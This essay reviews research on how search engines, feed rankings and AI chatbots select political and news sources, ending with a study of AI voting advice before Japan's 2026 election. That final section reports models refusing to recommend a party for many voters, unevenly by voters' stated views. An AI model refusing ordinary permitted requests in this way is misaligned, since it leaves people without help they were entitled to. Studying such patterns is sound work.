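Few people always search in neutral terms. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2026) took 57 contested topics from the debate website ProCon.org and searched for each alone, with "Biden" added, and with "Trump" added. They collected results from Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News within ten hours in late September 2024, and analysed the top 20.

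Adding a politician's name generally made the headlines more varied in meaning, and Google's results changed the least. Using published ratings of news outlets, the researchers found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning outlets than Google did. Searches that included "Biden" returned outlets with slightly worse accuracy records than searches for the topic alone did.

The oddest result is that adding "Trump" to a query seems to have moved the mix of outlets to the left. Poudel and Weninger call the shift left-leaning in some passages and only more partisan in others, so the direction of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. They suggest that the engines may be balancing the query, or that left-leaning outlets may write more about politicians they oppose. The second explanation doesn't require the engines to treat the query differently. Someone who types "tariffs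 Trump" is asking for articles about Trump, whatever they think of him, and the engine may just be returning the ones that exist.

The researchers also had GPT-4 label how each headline framed its subject, and they report more headlines about conflict and political tactics when the query named a politician. These labels deserve some caution because when people labelled a sample of the same headlines, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

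A search engine can influence the query by suggesting searches as the user types. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) collected suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians. Over two days in February 2022, they entered each name into Google, then entered the suggestions that came back, to a depth of eight levels. They also entered each name followed by each letter of the alphabet. This produced 21,407 suggestions, which they cleaned and sorted into political, personal and location-related groups.

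The researchers found little bias in the search suggestions for politicians' names. Neither a politician's age nor party made a significant difference, except that members of Bavaria's CSU drew fewer political suggestions. Women's names drew more political suggestions than men's. Earlier studies, which looked only at the first ten suggestions, had found the opposite. Gender explained about 7% of the variation. A difference that large would arise by chance 4.5% of the time, and the researchers ran many such comparisons, so the gender difference may not be real.

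Averages like these can miss the worst cases. Haak and Schaer recount how the wife of a former German president took legal action against Google in 2012 over defamatory search suggestions attached to her name. The news coverage led more people to search for and click on those phrases, which strengthened the suggestions.

### What real people see on Google

Pariser's filter bubble is a claim about individuals, so testing it requires user accounts with a history. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended a method they had first published in 2013. Their main problem was noise in the results. Google says that results can differ by time, place and data centre. The company may also be testing a change on some users, and one search can affect the next. For example, when the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing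 chain Urban Outfitters, Google listed the chain's shops in Hawaii along with the local ones.

After controlling for these factors, the audit compared the results of 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts. Personalisation changed an average of 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's, or one or two links on a page of ten. Links near the bottom changed more often than those near the top. Results for political queries were among those that varied most.

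To find the cause, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time and ran 120 queries from them. They varied login status, location, profile details, browser, and the histories of searches, clicks and websites visited. Only login status and location had an effect they could distinguish from noise.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) recorded both the search results people saw and what they did with them. Volunteers installed a browser extension during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. It saved 105,327 Google pages seen by 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 seen by 459 people in 2020. The researchers also collected the results people clicked and the websites they visited, whether or not they reached them through Google.

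They scored each news site from −1 to +1 by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter, and compared the average scores for strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

| Gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

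The 2020 gap in what Google showed is comparable to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what people visited is comparable to that between Fox News and Breitbart. Even the small gap in what Google showed came largely from differences in people's age, other characteristics and search terms.

Unreliable news sites followed a similar pattern. In 2020, at least one such site appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's results pages, while these sites made up 1.86% of the news that participants visited. The first figure is a share of pages and the second is a share of visits, so they are not strictly comparable. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to these sites. Earlier studies also found that these visits were concentrated among a small number of people.

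The filter bubble hypothesis looks mostly wrong for ordinary web search, at least up to 2020. The different "BP" results that Pariser's two friends got could have come from location, a recent search or a test by Google, even if Google knew nothing about either of them. Partisans saw much the same news on Google but chose different news to read. Robertson's participants were a few hundred volunteers who let researchers watch them browse, so they may not be typical, but Hannák and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method.

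Search engines may still create gaps in what people know. If users' choice of search terms shapes what they see, those who know which terms to use will get better pages. Even without personalizing results, an engine can show everyone the same slant, as the European election audit suggests. Neither study covers chatbots with memory.

### Turning a feed's ranking off

The usual baseline for a ranked feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

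*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. The study included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From October to December, a randomly chosen group got chronological feeds and the rest kept their ranked ones.

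The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share on Facebook rose by more than two thirds. Uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half. So Facebook's ranking had been promoting uncivil content and suppressing content from untrustworthy sources.

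After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other).

Related experiments from the same project had similar results. In one, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds by about a third and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that showing users about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effects on attitudes. Average users had seen little of this content before the change.

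The experiment most relevant to information inequality removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news and knew less about the news as a result. But when the researchers weighted the results to represent all Facebook users, they could no longer distinguish the drop in knowledge from zero.

Iyer gives some possible reasons for the lack of effects. Three months may be too short, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they posted and shared. People also got most of their information elsewhere. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration with Meta, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

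### Turning it on

The later experiment on X, run without the company's involvement, tested switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one and the reverse. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited American users in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between the two feeds. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

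Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and to view Ukraine's president negatively. On a combined index of these opinions, the ranked feed shifted people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had almost no effect on the same index (0.017 standard deviations, not statistically significant). Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

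A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants got under each setting.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. It favoured conservative posts only in comparison with the chronological feed, so here too, which side the feed appears to favour depends on the baseline. The largest proportional change in the table was in posts from news outlets, which fell by more than half.

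### Why the feed experiments seem to disagree

The Meta and X experiments conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues turned ranking off on Meta's platforms and found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change when they turned ranking off on X, but they found that attitudes changed when they turned it on.

Their explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Someone who sees a conservative activist's post there may like it and follow the account, and will then keep seeing the activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed. Consistent with this, people who moved to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. On this view, the Meta experiment came too late to measure the effect of ranking,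 because its participants had already spent years choosing accounts while using the ranked feed.

The main weakness in this argument is that people on X's chronological feed had deliberately left the default. They were also older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Reweighting the data for these differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they see. The platforms and years differ too. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that turned ranking on for new Facebook users.

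Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar lean on X in November 2024 without human participants. They ran 1,120 accounts, each with an invented personality, and had GPT-4o decide which posts to like and which accounts to follow. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed, while left-leaning posts did not increase significantly. For right-leaning accounts, left-leaning posts were rarer in the ranked feed. Changing only the age, sex or location that X could detect had almost no effect on average, although it shifted the feeds of different personalities in opposite directions. An audit with simulated users measures how X responds to a given pattern of behaviour without measuring how many people behave that way.

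Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that tested new feed rankings on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The experiment followed 2,000 users for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Ranking by engagement increased political content and moral outrage, and made people worse at judging what others considered normal. A chronological feed and a more diversified ranking exposed users to less contentious material and still gave them a good experience.

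Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one inserted stories from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. They had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news.

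Rankings can greatly change what people see and sometimes slightly change what they think, but researchers have had trouble detecting any effect on what people know. The X experiment, whose ranked feed displaced the most news, did not measure knowledge. An unchanged average could also hide a gain among people who follow politics and a loss among those who don't.

### Access to data under EU law

Most of these researchers depended either on a company's goodwill or on volunteers willing to install software. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them another way to get data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large.

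These companies must give qualifying researchers access without undue delay to information that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. To get internal data, such as records of what a feed showed people, researchers apply to a national regulator, and the company must provide the data if the regulator approves the project. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The project must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to elections and public debate. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025.

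With such records, researchers could compare what Google shows with what people click across a whole country, whereas Robertson and colleagues had a few hundred volunteers. They could also check whether searches for radical-right parties rose before or after those parties became prominent in the results. They could not use Article 40 to repeat the Facebook experiment, because it gives them access to data but does not let them change anyone's feed. Damião and colleagues think the Act also covers language models, but a chatbot's owner has to give researchers this access only if the Commission has designated the service.

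## Which sources AI answers cite

A *source pool* is the set of websites a system draws on to answer many questions. One answer about tariffs may cite a farming magazine by chance, but if ten thousand answers hardly ever cite one, people who rely on that system will rarely read what farmers think. Auditors describe source pools by sending the same long list of questions to several systems and counting the websites they cite.

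*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, March 2026) compares Google's ordinary links, Google's AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini, using 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through the developer interface, both with web search (which they call "Search GPT") and without it. Results from a fifth system, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, supported the main findings.

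| | Google's links | AI Overviews | Search GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 9–10 | 7 (mean) | 3 (median) |
| Questions for which it cited Wikipedia | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Share of citations to encyclopedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Share to news outlets | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |
| Share to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

Google's links included Wikipedia more often than Search GPT's answers did, but as one link among nine or ten. When Search GPT cites Wikipedia, a typical reader gets only two other sources. (Google showed an AI Overview for only 58% of the questions, which may explain some of the low figures in that column.)

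Huang and colleagues also listed the 100 websites that each system cited most. Search GPT's list had a Jaccard overlap of 25% with the list for Google's links, which means that the two lists shared about 40 websites out of 160 different ones. Its overlap with the list for AI Overviews was 24%. Google's two lists overlapped by 68%, presumably because AI Overviews come from a Gemini model that works together with Google's ordinary ranking, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains.

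An "answer bubble", as the researchers use the term, forms when each platform answers the same question differently and users can't tell. Unlike Pariser's filter bubble, it doesn't require personalisation, so everyone who uses the same system can be in the same bubble.

### What an overlap figure means

Jaccard overlap depends partly on how many sources each system cites. If Search GPT cites three pages for a question and all three are among Google's ten links, the overlap is 30%, even though someone using Google could have found all three. *Rank-biased overlap* also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists, where people look first.

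Two chatbots can also draw on the same pool of sources overall but never cite the same source for the same question. For example, one might cite the Associated Press about Ohio and PBS about Maine, while the other does the reverse.

Neither kind of Jaccard figure accounts for how often a system uses a site. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), only 103 of the 3,183 websites used as sources for Chinese questions, or 3%, appeared on both services. One of the 103 was Baidu's own encyclopedia, which counts for no more in that figure than a site cited once. Most source pools have a few heavily used sites and many rarely used ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 websites supplied 30% of ChatGPT's citations, while 83% of the websites it cited appeared no more than twice. Two chatbots could therefore rely on the same 25 sites and still have very little overlap across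 their whole pools.

An overlap figure also needs a noise baseline. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025 and collected the ordinary links, the AI Overview and an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The links and the AI Overview had an average of 18% of their pages in common, and the AI Overview and Gemini only 11%. When the researchers repeated 100 of the queries with nothing changed, the overlap was 78% for the links, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini. Chance therefore can't explain most of the difference between the systems. (These baselines are also far above the 17–18% that Pu and colleagues found for ChatGPT on health questions, so auditors can't borrow a baseline from one system to judge another.)

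But ordinary search engines can differ from each other more than generative search differs from ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found that, for the same 100 queries, Google's links overlapped less with Bing's links (a rank-biased overlap of 0.14) than with Google's AI Overviews (0.23). People who used Bing were already getting different pages from people who used Google long before either company added AI summaries. Now far more people use alternatives to Google's links, and many of them read an answer without opening any pages.

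### From the citation to the text

Huang and colleagues estimated how much of each cited page ended up in the answer. They split each system's answers to 1,100 questions into single factual statements, then used a language model to estimate how strongly the best-matching passage on each cited page supported each statement.

Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average of the pages cited alongside them in AI Overviews, and 2.6 points above it in Search GPT. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews, and Search GPT cited too few of them to measure. Most of a summary with a Reddit link under it matches other pages better, though someone who sees the link might assume that the summary includes what Reddit users said.

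The method favours long pages, because a page with more passages has more chances of a good match. When the researchers averaged over all the passages on a page, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. If the forum pages were short, their length may explain some of the gap for forums. The posts could also have scored low because they were irrelevant to the question, but the study did not assess relevance.

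The answers also differed in how tentative they sounded. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text from GPT-4o-mini without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. Because AI Overviews use a Google model, only the two GPT-4o-mini figures compare the same model with and without search.

Even the 40% fall is only relative to answer length. With search, GPT-4o-mini's average answer grew from 87 words to 140, so by a rough calculation it contained about two tentative words either way. Words of certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, although by less. Huang and colleagues suspect that the answers sound surer than their sources justify. They may be right, but their counts compare answers with each other, not with the sources, and a model has less reason to be tentative about a fact it has just looked up.

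The study has other limits. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the questions date from around 2018. Most ask for facts, like "when was the first cell phone call made", a question from the same collection. The researchers searched from one place in Illinois, did not measure political lean and did not test whether readers noticed any of these differences.

### Five models and 35 Senate races

The Senate study by Miyazaki and Thompson used much newer models and a subject people disagree about. They collected more than 15,750 answers in 18 days, or about five per model per race per day. Claude often searched for polls, GPT and Gemini often searched for the candidates' positions, and Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote.

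The models cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. GPT cited the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, while Claude most often cited Yahoo, Gemini cited PBS, and Grok cited *The New York Times*. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls.

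Suppose two neighbours in Ohio ask about their Senate race. The one who uses GPT will probably learn how to cast a ballot and what the candidates say about themselves, while the one who uses Claude will learn more about who is ahead and what journalists have written. Both could get accurate answers without a slant, but they would know different things on election day. The GPT user would also have read more material written by the campaigns, which has obvious drawbacks but comes from the candidates themselves.

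The overlap between the models' sources was under 10% for most pairs, but this probably understates how much material they had in common. Yahoo republishes stories from other outlets, so Claude could cite on Yahoo the same article that GPT cited on the Associated Press's own site, and a count of sources would treat the two as different. Some publishers also block some companies' crawlers, so the models' preferences don't necessarily reflect how they rate the sources' quality.

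Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a larger audit of the same elections that used a wider range of questions. The audit covered 151,872 answers, with almost 1.6 million citations, from seven platforms about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. Local and regional news made up 17% of citations, national news 10.8%, social media 6% and campaign websites 4.6%. The share for campaign websites was far higher for GPT in the Senate study, which shows how much these shares depend on the questions and platforms studied.

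The sources cited also vary by month. In October, the platforms cited social media much less than before, especially Instagram, and cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social networks combined.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. When questions repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten of the races, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the share to local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets and fact-checkers also gained. Gardner attributes this to the questions rather than the platform. As with search engines, someone who asks about an accusation they have heard gets different sources from someone who asks who the candidate is. The audit tested only attacks on Democrats, so it can't show whether attacks on Republicans have the same effect.

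### Canadian reporting without credit

When a chatbot retells a news story, the outlet that did the reporting may not appear in the answer. For *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) chose 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published that February. On 27 and 28 February, they used the developer interface to ask four small models, with web search on, about the subjects of these articles. One question was about suburban malls and condo development around Toronto, and did not mention the newspaper that had investigated the topic.

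| Model | Answers covering some of the article's distinctive reporting | Answers linking to any Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 66% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 29% |

The models named the outlet in only 1–16% of these answers. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the rates rose to 74–97%. Bridgman and Owen conclude that companies could have their chatbots credit sources by default. That is probably true, but the high rates are weak evidence for it because the user had already supplied the name.

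The first column also counts coverage generously. Another language model rated the coverage, and in most cases it classed the answer as only a partial paraphrase of the article. That may still be enough for someone who wanted the gist.

Paywalls made little difference, often because another site had a free version. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones. In a small check of the consumer products, Claude credited the magazine *Toronto Life* with facts about a cancelled condo project that the *Toronto Star* had reported behind its paywall, which shows that a genuine citation can still credit the wrong newsroom.

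Bridgman and Owen also asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search turned off. The models named the public broadcaster CBC as a source 238 times, *The Globe and Mail* 93 times, the *Toronto Star* 10 times and the *Montreal Gazette* once. Grok produced 95% of all such mentions, so the ranking mostly reflects that one model. But the order was similar when models, mainly Claude, couldn't answer and suggested outlets to check instead. They suggested CBC 1,972 times, the *Star* 133 times and the *Gazette* 3 times. Regional papers in cities such as Calgary and Ottawa were almost never named, although the stories came from national outlets' coverage, which put local papers at a disadvantage.

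Of the answers that showed some knowledge of a story from before the model's training cutoff, 92% mentioned no source. Citation audits miss this part of the selection because answers written from training data have no links to count.

### Whose Reddit comments survive

Reddit Answers, the discussion site Reddit's generative search tool, writes answers from users' posts and comments. Because these discussions are public, researchers can compare what the tool selected with what it left out, which is rarely possible on the open web. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan turned a year of posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 short questions and submitted each one to Reddit Answers three times. They then collected the full discussions behind the answers, which contained 14.7 million comments.

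In the first step, retrieval, two runs of the same question found exactly the same posts in 42% of cases for large communities and 25% for small ones. Every question came from a real post, and the tool found that post for 36% of questions from large communities and 43% from small ones. Posts with more votes were more likely to be found. For questions from small communities, about two thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. Someone who asks about a pension in New Zealand could therefore get advice from a forum where most people live under different pension rules.

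The tool then selects comments from the discussions it finds. The typical selected comment had more votes than 91% of the comments in its discussion and appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 45% and 5.9 hours for comments left out. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of the selected ones. Even among comments with similar votes, position and age, the tool tended to select formal comments and those telling people what they should do, and to leave out personal accounts. The study can't fully rule out that the tool simply selects the comments that best answer the question, although the main patterns held up in several checks.

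Rewriting removes much of the remaining personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers written from them. "My claim took nine months" might become "claims can take nine months". The reader loses the clue that this happened to one person, unless the answer also quotes the comment.

These communities discuss money, health, law and family life, so the results may not carry over to political arguments. If they do, a comment about tariffs posted six hours into a discussion has little chance of appearing in the answer if it gets no votes. General chatbots may not retrieve the discussion at all. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through the developer interface, 18 of 4,932 citations led to Reddit. When searching was optional, GPT-5 searched the web for 20% of the questions.

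### Different sources, different accounts?

AI answers that cite different sources can still give the same account of an issue. Two answers about tariffs could cite six pages each, with none in common, and both say that the average household paid $200 more, because all twelve pages repeat the same government estimate. Two answers could also cite the same page and give different accounts, if one used only the part about revenue and the other only the part about prices.

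Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared the content of AI answers as well as their sources in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. In September 2025 they sent 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and other subjects to Google's ordinary search and five generative systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. A language model identified the main concepts in the results for each query and marked which ones each system mentioned. The generative systems covered 71% to 78% of the concepts on average, and the titles and extracts on Google's first page covered 78%.

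The systems covered about the same amount, but not always the same concepts. On a given query, the concepts in a generative answer overlapped with those in Google's results by 60–68%. Pu and colleagues found a similar overlap in clinical ideas, 62%, when they asked ChatGPT the same health question again. The two studies measured ideas differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the difference in content between systems may be the ordinary variation seen when one system answers the same question twice.

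Sources can also change without much effect on the breadth of the answers. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the queries after about two months, AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages with the first round, yet their total coverage of concepts was largely stable. A stable total doesn't show that the answers covered the same concepts, though, because a system could cover three quarters of the concepts both times and leave out a different quarter each time.

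The Reddit audit had similar results. When a question from a large community was run twice, the two answers typically shared 60% of their posts and scored 0.91 on a measure of similarity in meaning. For small communities, the overlap in posts fell to 43%, but the similarity score fell only to 0.89. Answers to different questions from the same large community had a similarity score of about 0.33.

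None of these measures can establish that two answers reach the same conclusion. Kirsten and colleagues also asked questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, and repeated them five minutes later with the models' randomness turned down where possible. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. An AI Overview answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then five minutes later answered that it does.

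Sources make some difference to the text of AI answers. Grossman and colleagues compared summaries before and after trivial edits to queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". The more the sources overlapped, the more words the summaries shared, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in source overlap account for about 38% and 30% of the variation in how similar the summaries were. The model's choice of words and points presumably accounts for some of the rest.

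How much accounts differ also seems to depend on the issue. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok said about six Senate races for two months before the November election. The chatbots agreed on health care but gave voters different answers about prices.

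## How blocked, partisan and imitation news sites affect answers

A chatbot can't use a newspaper's article about tariffs unless it can find and read the article. Many newspapers now try to stop AI companies from reading their sites, while most organisations that want to persuade people leave theirs open.

Websites usually refuse crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they don't want and the pages those crawlers should not visit. The file is a request, so it works only if the crawler's owner respects it. AI companies often run one crawler to collect training text and another for search, and a publisher can refuse either or both.

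A paywall limits non-subscribers to an article's headline and a few lines. A chatbot can often get the same story from a free site, which is probably why paywalls made little difference in Bridgman and Owen's audit of Canadian news. But there may be no free version of a long investigation of a town council.

Some publishers sell AI companies a licence to use their articles. These deals probably favour big publishers, because one contract with a national newspaper brings in more articles than one with a small-town weekly. The terms are usually private, so an auditor who finds that a chatbot often cites one outlet can't easily tell whether that outlet's articles were more useful or the AI company had paid for them.

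A political party wants people to copy its pages, so it has little reason to block crawlers or charge for access. Suppose the web has 100 pages about a tariff: 60 from newspapers, 20 from parties and lobby groups, and 20 from other sources. If a chatbot can no longer read 45 of the newspaper pages, the partisan share of what it can read rises from 20% to 36% without anyone publishing anything new.

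### Voting advice in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) argue that something like this affected voting advice before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. The prime minister called the election four days before a 13-day campaign began, so voters had little time to study the eleven parties on the ballot.

During the last week of the campaign, the researchers sent prompts in Japanese to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X. They used the developer interface, with web search on. In each prompt, they described a man or woman from a city or the countryside in one of 11 regions, and asked the model to name one party to vote for. Most prompts also included the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues, in a left-leaning or right-leaning version.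 These combinations make 1,100 different voters, and repeating them across models and days produced the study's 36,300 synthetic profiles.

A voter's gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative governing party, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points. Policy opinions changed recommendations by 50 to 98 points, according to the study's summary, though some of the important effects were smaller. Voters who wanted to amend the constitution were 50–68 points more likely to be recommended the LDP than voters who gave no opinion. Those who wanted to keep the constitution unchanged were 37–98 points more likely to be recommended the Japanese Communist Party.

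Most people would want voting advice to depend heavily on their opinions, but it is odd how often the advice was to vote Communist. No left-leaning position in the study was unique to the Communists, and the Social Democrats and another left-wing party, Reiwa Shinsengumi, shared many of them. In a newspaper questionnaire, the Social Democrats favoured closer relations with China, while the Communists took neither side. Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communists when a voter wanted to cooperate with China.

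The table shows how much five left-leaning opinions raised the chance of a Communist recommendation, in percentage points, compared with giving no opinion.

| Opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok without X | Grok with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Move away from nuclear power | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 | 67 |
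| Cooperate with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| End the tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The convergence on the Communists was strong on some issues and absent on others. GPT-5 Mini was 72 points more likely to recommend the LDP to voters who wanted more foreign workers, an opinion the study classes as left-leaning.

When voters gave no opinion, the models rarely recommended the Communists (7% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and under 2% for the rest). GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the LDP in 41–50% of these answers, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to choose in more than half. GPT-5 Mini also refused to choose a party for 38% of voters who wanted to limit foreign workers, so some people got less help because of their views.

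### The open party newspaper

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the pages the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata* ("Red Flag"), on a website open to everyone, including crawlers. In 2025 Japan's newspaper association called on AI companies to respect robots.txt and noted that the major newspapers were already using it to restrict crawlers. *Akahata* also looks like an ordinary newspaper, with a masthead, news stories and signed editorials. According to *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), the models treated the party's material as a credible news source.

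GPT-5 Mini's citations fit this account. In 42% of its answers, it cited party websites, mainly the Communists' own, more than any other kind of source. National newspapers were the most-cited kind in only 13%.

The evidence that the models mistook party pages for journalism is weaker. In a separate test, the researchers asked four models to label each of 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, and they usually recognised party pages. Of the 44 pairings of a model with a party page, only two produced the answer "news" more than half the time, and neither involved GPT-5 Mini, the model that relied most on party sites. GPT-5 Mini may still have given the party's claims too much weight when writing a recommendation, but the labelling test didn't measure that.

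(For *Akahata* itself, "news" may not even be a wrong answer. It does report news, and a party does own it.)

### Did the sources cause the recommendations?

Grok's results don't fit the blocking explanation well. Without X, it relied mainly on newspapers in 48% of its answers, far more than GPT-5 Mini did, yet it showed some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. Its most-cited site was that of *Nikkei*, the business newspaper, so the barriers didn't keep every model from finding newspaper pages. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the citation patterns don't explain the differences between models. They also describe the effects of broader blocking as a future risk, which is hard to reconcile with blocking as the cause of what they had already observed.

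Their most useful check was to repeat the experiment with search turned off, which they did on 11 March, after the election, using four of the original set-ups. GPT-4o Mini and Grok moved left-leaning voters towards the Communists at least as strongly without search as with it, while the effect weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 17 March they tested four of the companies' most powerful models.

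| Rise in Communist recommendations for left-leaning voters | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 96 of its 100 prompts when search was off. The samples were small, and the baseline for these percentages is each model's answers to only four prompts without an opinion. Even so, turning search off should have made more difference if *Akahata*'s articles reached the recommendations mainly through live search.

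The open website could still have influenced the models through training. Companies also use crawlers to collect training text, and a free party newspaper may supply a good deal of it. The runs without search can't be used to separate this influence from that of everything else the models learned about Japanese politics.

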